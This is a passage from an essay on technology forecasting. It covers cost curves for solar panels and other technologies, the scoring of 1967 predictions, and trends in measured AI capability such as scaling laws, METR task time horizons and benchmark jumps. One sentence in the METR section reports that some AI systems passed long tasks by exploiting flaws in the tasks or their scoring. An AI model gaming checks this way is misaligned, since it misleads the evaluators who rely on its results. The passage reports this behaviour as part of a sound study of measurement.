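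Mamba didn't replace the transformer, but some developers have combined the two approaches. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, use a method broadly similar to Mamba's, which needs less computation, in three out of every four layers and the transformer's full comparison in the fourth. The two-technology model excludes such mixtures because its buyers have to choose either A or B. Where engineers can combine designs, they can change an early winner piece by piece without abandoning it.

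GPUs have also faced competition. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of them. Graphcore, a British company whose chips differed more from GPUs, struggled to find customers and sold itself to SoftBank in 2024. TPUs are built around matrix multiplication, the same arithmetic that transformers do on GPUs, so developers can move existing models to them by adapting the software. A model that needed very different arithmetic would face the same problem as the Dvorak keyboard. Chipmakers would have little reason to build chips for it until people used it, and few people could use it until those chips existed.

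## Cost curves and the record of long-range technology forecasts

A forecaster may be able to estimate roughly what a technology will cost without knowing which design will win. In 1956, solar panels cost $256 per watt of output in full sunlight, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 they cost 82 cents per watt. Nobody in 1956 could have listed the inventions behind that fall, but from 1980 onward the price dropped by about 10 percent a year on average, a trend that was easy to extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far ahead such trends hold, using solar panels and 52 other technologies.

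### A trend with permanent shocks

The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general form of the law is that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year.

Real costs are less regular, so Farmer and Lafond add random shocks. If *y*ₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, then

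*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a shock with standard deviation *K*. For solar panels, μ is −0.10 and *K* is 0.15, so the price falls by about 10 percent in a typical year but rises in about one year in four. This model is a random walk with drift, in which shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price by 15 percent, the forecaster extends the trend from the new price and doesn't expect a return to the old line. On average, this method gave more accurate forecasts than fitting a line to the data and treating departures from it as temporary.

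To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and apply the average rate of change over the past *m* years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which adds *K*²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated rate is also slightly wrong. An average of *m* yearly changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecast repeats the mistake every year for τ years, which adds *K*²τ²/*m*. The total is

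error variance = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

With a *K* of 0.15 and 20 years of data, the bracket for a forecast 20 years ahead is 20 + 400/20 = 40, so the variance is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.95. Because the errors are in the logarithm of cost, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the cost by e^0.95, or about 2.6. If the forecast is $1, the actual cost has about a two-thirds chance of being between 39 cents and $2.60.

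### Six thousand forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 records of costs or prices, covering chemicals, energy, computer hardware, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. For each of the other 53, they made forecasts from every possible starting year, up to 20 years ahead, using only the six most recent annual costs at that point. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

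The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks were correlated, so an unusually good year tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a measure of this correlation and set it to match the observed errors. The table shows the factor that corresponds to one standard deviation, again with a *K* of 0.15 and 20 years of data.

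| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The figures in the last column are the safer guide, but even they may be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, and a forecaster in 1970 wouldn't have known which trends would last. According to Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, the vast majority of technologies have not become cheaper after inflation. The test therefore shows how well a trend can be extended once a technology is known to be improving, but not how to identify such technologies in advance. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there were also signs that progress was slightly slower than the trend implied.

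### How this differs from chaos

In Heninger's pinball game, every bounce multiplies an existing error by at least 5. The cost model, by contrast, hardly magnifies an error in today's price. If a forecaster with 20 years of data records that price 5 percent too high, the 20-year forecast is only about 10 percent too high. Half of that error comes from the starting price and half from its effect on the estimated trend. Measuring today's price more precisely barely helps, because most of the forecast error comes from future shocks.

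Errors in cost forecasts also grow much more slowly than errors in predicting a pinball's path. If the shocks to cost are independent, forecasting 20 years ahead instead of 10 multiplies the typical error in the logarithm of cost by 1.6. In pinball, going from 5 bounces to 10 multiplies the error by at least 3,125.

Errors in cost forecasts, like those in pinball, eventually grow exponentially, though logarithms hide this. Far enough ahead, uncertainty about the rate of cost change dominates, and the ratio between actual and forecast cost grows by about 3.4 percent a year in this example. A longer cost record slows that growth, whereas measuring a pinball more precisely doesn't change how fast the error in predicting its path grows.

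We can also ask when the trend stops beating a baseline forecast that costs will stay the same as today. Both forecasts miss future shocks equally, but the trend forecast adds an error variance of *K*²τ²/*m*, while the no-change forecast adds μ²τ². The τ² cancels, so the trend is the better choice at every distance if *m* is greater than *K*²/μ². Solar panels need only 2.25 years of data to meet this condition. Aluminum, whose price fell by about 2 percent a year with a *K* of 0.08, needs 16 years. Correlated shocks roughly double both figures. Under this model, the forecast horizon for solar prices is unlimited, but in practice it ends when the process itself changes.

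### Does time lower costs, or production?

The main alternative to Moore's law is the *experience curve*, or Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It states that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = *a* × (cumulative production)^(−*b*)

Suppose each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by 20 percent. If cumulative production grows by 40 percent a year, it doubles about every two years, and the cost falls at a constant rate of about 10 percent a year, as under Moore's law. If growth slows to 10 percent, a doubling takes about seven years and the cost falls by 3 percent a year.

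The two laws are hard to tell apart because production of improving technologies has usually grown exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law's cost forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters for policy. Under Moore's law costs fall whatever anyone does, while under Wright's law a subsidy that increases production also makes costs fall faster. Way and colleagues prefer Wright's law for this reason, but they note that experience doesn't directly lower costs and only accompanies things that do, such as research. Falling costs also increase sales, so we can't tell from the correlation between production and cost how much a subsidy would lower costs.

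Moore's law and Wright's law should soon predict different costs for solar power, because its growth has to slow. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that at recent growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so the slowdown has to come before then. They forecast that solar electricity in 2050 will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's.

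Forecasters who use Wright's law must also decide which experience counts toward lowering a technology's costs. *The structure of technological learning* finds that forecasts for electrolyzers, which make hydrogen from water, can differ materially even with the same learning rate, depending on whether experience with one variant, or in one region, lowers costs in others. More precise cost data won't settle which assumption is right for a young technology.

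### Why a total can be steadier than its parts

Way and colleagues point out that costs can be predictable even if the innovations that lower them are not. Averaging is one likely reason. Suppose 100 firms contribute equally to a technology's progress, and each firm's yearly contribution has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If the firms succeed and fail independently, the average has a standard deviation of only 30/√100, or 3 points.

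Replacing one design with another can also keep a trend going. Buyers can switch to whichever design is cheapest, so one that stalls needn't hold up the trend. Computing kept getting cheaper as it moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors, but the rate of improvement wasn't constant. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which long-run progress in computing was faster than exponential, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

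Solar power provides some direct evidence of averaging. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues found in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* that wind and solar often grow in bursts within a country, commonly after policy changes, and that these bursts add up to fairly steady growth.

**Shared shocks.** Averaging works much less well when the same events affect everyone. If the yearly results of any two firms in the example have a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the average is 15 points instead of 3, and adding a million more firms would leave it at 15. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) found that nearly every forecast of 2019 energy costs was too high, whichever method produced it. This looks like a shared shock, and they suspect that policies and market forces had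 changed the whole sector at once.

A total is also less steady when one member dominates it. China installed 57 percent of the world's new solar capacity in 2025, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025*. With shares that uneven, independent surprises in national installations cancel out no better than they would among three equal countries. In early 2025 BloombergNEF, an energy research company, expected the world to install 753 gigawatts (GW) in 2026. By October 2026 it had cut that forecast to 584 GW, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). China had slowed more than expected, and slightly faster growth elsewhere couldn't make up for it.

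Wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper a year, but Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen in almost three decades. As turbines get cheaper, these costs make up more of the total. They therefore expect wind power to cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never less than about $35.

Physics can impose a similar floor. Coal plants turn about a third of their fuel's energy into electricity, so even doubling that to two thirds would only halve the fuel they need. But forecasters have often placed floors too high. Way and colleagues show that solar costs repeatedly fell below the minimums built into energy models. The floor for wind has a better basis because it comes from a long flat record, but that trend could also end.

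From the 1990s to 2020, falling interest rates made it about 1 percent cheaper each year to finance wind and solar projects in most countries. Rates rose sharply from 2022, and the trend reversed. Policy can change just as abruptly. The International Energy Agency cut its forecast of US renewable growth by almost half in a single year, which its *Renewable electricity* attributes to the early end of tax credits and new restrictions on projects. Past price data would not have revealed either change in advance.

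### Solar forecasts against the outcome

Way and colleagues compared how fast the cost of building solar power systems fell between 2010 and 2020 with 2,905 projections from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. For comparison, the table adds a simple trend forecast based on panel prices, which had been falling by 10 percent a year.

| Forecast | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
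|---|---|---|
| Average of the projections | 2.6% | 77 |
| Most optimistic projection | under 6% | over 54 |
| Extending the trend in panel prices | 10% | 35 |
| Actual | 15% | 20 |

The trend forecast was also too cautious, but it missed by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.9 for the average projection. Modelers say their projections show the consequences of stated assumptions and are not forecasts. The distinction is fair, but governments still used these projections to judge what cutting emissions would cost.

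Experts erred in the opposite direction on nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Meng and colleagues found that statistical models came closer than experts to the actual costs in 2019, and that the experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels, which started in 2013, had a central value of 30 cents a watt for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual cost at 26 cents in 2020 money, or about 23 cents in 2013 money. The forecast was close, but this is a weak test because its one-standard-deviation range was 15 to 62 cents. Later prices may be a poorer guide to costs, because over 90 percent of major Chinese solar manufacturers made a loss in 2026 during a price war, according to Business Today's *India saved $100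 billion on fossil fuel imports in last 15 years*.

The amount of solar power installed has been harder to forecast than its cost. In its outlooks from 2002 to 2010, the IEA projected that the world would add 1 to 5 GW in 2015. The world added 50 GW, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by Unearthed, which is part of the campaign group Greenpeace. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* reports that the IEA kept underestimating growth because each year it raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected roughly constant installations from there.

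Extending the exponential trend in installations failed too. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond estimated, in a rough extrapolation without error estimates, that solar could reach 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if past growth continued. In 2025, solar supplied just over 8 percent of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar's share of the total was roughly 2 percent.

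Growth has since slowed sharply. Yearly solar installations grew by 85 percent in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025, according to SolarPower Europe, a trade association whose figures appear in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. The association expects an 8 percent fall in 2026, the first in over 20 years. The IEA now forecasts about 3,600 GW of new solar from 2026 to 2031, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). That is about 600 GW a year, almost the same as the 605 GW it counted for 2025. The IEA's earlier forecasts missed two decades of growth, but a flat forecast may now be about right, at least for a few years.

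New technologies usually follow an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially at first and then slowing toward a ceiling. Early data can't reveal that ceiling. Suppose a technology has a 1 percent share of its market and has been growing by 30 percent a year. If its ceiling is 40 percent instead of 20 percent, it reaches half its ceiling less than three years later, and its current growth rate differs by less than one percentage point, which ordinary yearly variation would hide. Jakhmola and colleagues simulate how growth in early-adopting countries might spread to others, rather than estimating the world's ceiling directly. In their central projection, solar supplies 21 percent of the world's electricity in 2050, with a middle range of 15 to 29 percent.

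### Scoring the predictions of 1967

Most long-range forecasts predict inventions, not prices. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each prediction.

Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45 percent of the forecasts had come true. The panel that rated them gave its highest ratings to forecasts of cheap communication, business computers, satellite broadcasting and the many uses of lasers, and its lowest to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defense.

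Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected about that share to come true, partly because they put roughly even bets on a separate list of "less likely" innovations. On that reading, they were badly overconfident. Giving each of the 100 forecasts a 90 percent chance would produce an average squared error of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50 percent every time.

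About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which included health, transportation and defense. Albright attributes this to the steady trends in cost and capability that computing and communication already showed by 1967. This fits the cost data, but Albright proposed it after seeing the results. The samples are also small, since one hundred forecasts in nine fields is about eleven per field on average. If every forecast had the same 45 percent chance of success, there would be about a one in eight chance that at least one field of that size got nine or more right.

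Vague wording makes any score uncertain. The panel disagreed widely about forecasts such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills," which were almost certain to come true. "Pervasive business use of computers" is clearer, but nobody recorded how likely other experts thought it was in 1967. Muehlhauser notes that without that baseline, we can't tell how much insight a correct forecast required.

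Other assessments don't show a simple decline in accuracy as the forecast horizon lengthens. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, rated the accuracy of forecasts from the 1990s as quite high. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the American predictions from that period had come true or were on the way to it, and that specialists in a field did no better than anyone else. The studies differ in field, period and standard of judgment, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the horizon. A fair test would score equally specific forecasts about the same technologies at 5, 10 and 20 years.

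Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies on society less accurately than the technologies themselves.

People remember only some predictions, which distorts the record further. If 1,000 people each made ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about one of them would get all ten right, and readers decades later might hear only of that person. People also remember spectacular mistakes. Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho checked what had been published about computers up to 1964. According to their abstract, reproduced by the IT History Society, it was only before 1950 that experts failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives, although popular accounts often claim that nobody foresaw the importance of computers. Albright avoided the problem of selective memory by scoring a complete list of predictions.

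### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that some forecasts are impossible in principle. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge influences history, and nobody can predict that growth by rational methods, so nobody can predict the course of history. The growth of knowledge is unpredictable because anyone who could state today what scientists will discover in 2050 would already have made the discovery.

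Alasdair MacIntyre applied this to radical invention in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, and so invents the wheel. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because describing the concept is the essential part of inventing it.

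These arguments succeed against forecasts that would have to describe the discovery itself. Farmer and Lafond could forecast that solar panels would cost 30 cents a watt in 2023 without knowing how engineers would lower the cost. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could likewise have predicted that people would find easier ways to move heavy loads.

Popper's statement of his argument's limits doesn't quite settle whether it covers costs. *Can we predict the future course of history?* reports that Popper accepts predictions that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions." His argument rules out predictions of historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. The growth of knowledge influences the price of solar panels, so on a literal reading the argument would rule out forecasts of that price too. The record of such forecasts counts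 against this reading. The argument is weak where it infers unpredictable effects from unpredictable discoveries. A cost that depends on many small improvements may be predictable even if no single improvement is, like the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses.

Popper's argument is stronger when a few large discoveries drive progress. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in an average year, but its *K* was 0.83, over five times that of solar panels. Even if the shocks are independent, a ten-year forecast based on that record has a one-standard-deviation error of a factor of about 35. New sequencing methods in the late 2000s caused much of the variation, and no one could have foreseen them from earlier prices alone.

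Cost curves also require a product that already exists and a unit to measure it in. They can't cover something nobody has thought of yet, and neither could Kahn and Wiener's list. A discovery is easier to anticipate if someone has already asked the right question. Physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964, so the concept was almost 50 years old when they detected the particle in 2012.

Forecasters can estimate when a technology will reach some level without describing the discoveries involved, but the date is less precise than the steady trend suggests. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar panels that cost a third as much in 2013 and wasn't getting cheaper. If solar's cost fell 10 percent a year, it would match the rival's in about 2024. The typical error in the logarithm of the cost that far ahead is about 0.77, and dividing it by the yearly fall of 0.10 gives an error of nearly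 eight years in the date. This calculation assumes the forecaster knows exactly what level solar has to reach. The level required for a machine to do something no machine has done before is usually uncertain too.

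## Measured AI progress: steady overall trends and sudden changes in particular abilities

AI progress has no natural unit like dollars per watt, so researchers measure how well a model predicts text, how it scores across many tests, and how long a task it can complete. These measures have changed fairly smoothly for years, apart from one clear change of pace in 2024. Scores on individual tests are much less regular, and some have gone from almost zero to almost perfect in little more than a year.

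### Prediction error and computing power

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the computing used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or 0.89. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

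loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the irreducible error, which remains because earlier words never fully determine the next one. The formula implied that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used. For DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives a loss of 1.99. A model with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly the same amount of computing to train, and the formula gives it a lower loss of 1.94. DeepMind trained that model, Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

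OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from a curve fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The irreducible part of the loss, *E*, is less certain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69, but researchers at Epoch AI got 1.82 in 2024 when they refitted the formula to data read from the original charts.

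Loss now reflects less of AI progress than it used to. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) attributes the large gains of 2025 mostly to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning its way to a correct answer. It says these gains largely didn't need bigger training runs. Leading companies also rarely publish the losses of their newest models, so outsiders can't check whether the old scaling law still holds for them.

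### One index from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines at least four test scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen tests, according to Epoch AI. It uses an idea from the theory of exams. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty *b*, the probability of a correct answer is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting such curves to many results puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

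The best score rose by about 6 points a year until *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models. Extending the earlier trend to June 2026 gives a best score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. About 5 points of the difference came from a one-time jump when reasoning models appeared, and most of the rest came from the faster trend. Unlike a shock in Farmer and Lafond's cost model, the arrival of reasoning models changed the rate of progress as well as the level.

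Epoch's newer trend, fitted to models released up to June, reaches 168.8 in early December 2026. The 90 percent range for the next record-setting model is 165.2 to 175.0, which spans about eight months of progress. With a range this wide, short lulls are normal. In mid-August the trend stood at 164.5, and no model in Epoch's data had yet beaten Fable 5's June score.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change of pace was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, using only data up to a given date, and checked how well each curve predicted later models, then repeated the test with later dates. On three of the measures, the best description was one straight line for earlier models and a separate, steeper one for reasoning models. Several curves that keep getting steeper did almost as well, so the test shows an acceleration but not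 whether it is continuing. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers.

### How long a task can an AI system complete?

The *task time horizon* is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It has nothing to do with how far ahead anyone can forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI system then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks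 six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1. The system then has an 80 percent chance of completing a 3-hour task, but its success rate reaches 99 percent only for tasks of about 7 minutes.

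A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. When GPT-5 attempted tasks close to its time horizon, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which group a task belonged to could predict the result much better than from the average alone.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for some of the best-known models:

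| Model | Released | 50% task time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure has a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. At the recent rate of growth, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. This is uncertainty about what AI can do now, and harder tasks can reduce it. METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a new set with much longer tasks.

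The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. After a later correction it was about 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Over two years, that interval implies growth by a factor of between 25 and 130. Metavert also notes that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 percent illegitimate because the system had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring.

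Earlier extrapolations have been too low. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take a person 3 hours. Extrapolating from there to September 2026 gives 12 hours with a doubling time of 197 days, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019, and about 24 hours with the faster one of 131 days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, which can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. The comparison with GPT-5 is rough because the tasks changed in between.

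### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that real work is rarely like this, and that the human completion times come from a very small and unrepresentative group. METR accepts much of the first point and has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks. Its November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

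In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published from their own research. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. The gap exists partly because METR's times are for people new to a project, who work much more slowly than the company's own staff. Even so, Naam's figures are good evidence that an AI system with a benchmark time horizon of a work week can't necessarily do a week of ordinary research.

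The data are more mixed on Naam's further claim that progress on real work is far slower than the benchmarks imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. The October systems did better on the longer tasks than the March systems had done on tasks half as long, so by this measure the length of task at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. At METR's doubling time, it would have roughly tripled. Naam's comparison uses the 80 percent success level, which OpenAI's systems reach only on short tasks, and task length at that level grew more slowly.

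### Jumps on single tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version.

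Scores on other tests rose at quite different rates. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to 25 percent. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose only from 75 to 85 percent, partly because there was less room to improve.

A steady rise in ability can produce jumps like these if a test's questions are about equally hard. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model answers every question below its own level on Epoch's index and none above it, and that the best model's level rises 14 points a year. If a test's questions range in difficulty from 150 to 157, the best test score goes from zero to perfect in six months. If they range from 120 to 162, this takes three years. Similarly, a bundle of fibers breaks all at once if the fibers are nearly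 identical, and gradually if they vary more.

ARC-AGI-3 would fit this explanation if most of its games were within about nine points of each other, which is eight months of progress. But developers may also have trained their models on similar games after seeing the test, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the scores alone. In either case, a forecaster in March had little evidence to use, because a score near zero shows that the questions are too hard for current models but not by how much.

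### Contests to predict the scores

Since 2021, forecasters have competed to predict such scores. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the first contest from the forecasting platform Hypermind and reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7 percent by June 2022. It reached 50.3 percent, roughly what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 percent, and the best model scored 67.5 percent. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. Progress in recognizing actions in videos was also faster than expected. Scores improved more slowly than predicted only on the fourth test, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

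The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in a tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues more broadly that AI has matched people on many recent tests much sooner than expected, so policymakers can no longer rely on a stable list of things AI can't do.

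These misses provide less independent evidence than they seem to, because one advance can raise scores on several tests at once. But Hendry and Mizon would expect repeated errors in the same direction after a shift in the underlying process, and such errors give forecasters a reason to expect faster progress. Forecasters can also overcorrect. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths for late 2026 are more than 100 times those in the companies' data on real work, although the AI Futures Project was describing benchmark tasks and had warned of such a gap.

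### Does the score create the jump?

A separate dispute is about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, scores on a test of simple arithmetic stayed close to zero for versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply at that size.

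Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model has the same independent chance *p* of getting each one right. The chance of a perfect answer is *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
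| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A score that gives partial credit can rise steadily while an all-or-nothing score on the same task stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct arithmetic answers, GPT-3's improvement became smooth. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

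A finer score, such as the share of correct tokens, makes some abilities much easier to forecast because it records progress while the pass rate is still near zero. The pass rate may still matter more, since a program with one wrong line may not run. A forecaster can calculate the pass rate from the finer score, but the calculation magnifies small errors. For a ten-token answer, if the forecaster expects 92 percent of tokens to be right and the true figure is 88 percent, the forecast pass rate is 43 percent and the actual one is 28 percent. This magnification depends on the length of the answer and, unlike an error in predicting a pinball's path, doesn't keep growing with time.

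OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing, and the forecast was fairly accurate. But OpenAI's report on GPT-4 also describes a test on which larger models had been doing worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted a further decline, even with more precise measurements.

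### The same model trained twice

Some jumps remain even with a finer score. A number called the *random seed* controls the chance elements of training a neural network, including its starting parameters and the order in which it sees its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small networks to add numbers, changing only the seed between networks of the same size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one from networks that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one from networks that had largely failed.

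Zhao and colleagues then kept the seed fixed and compared networks of increasing size. The ability improved almost in a straight line with some seeds and appeared suddenly with others. The clusters also showed up in the loss, which reflects partial success, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain them.

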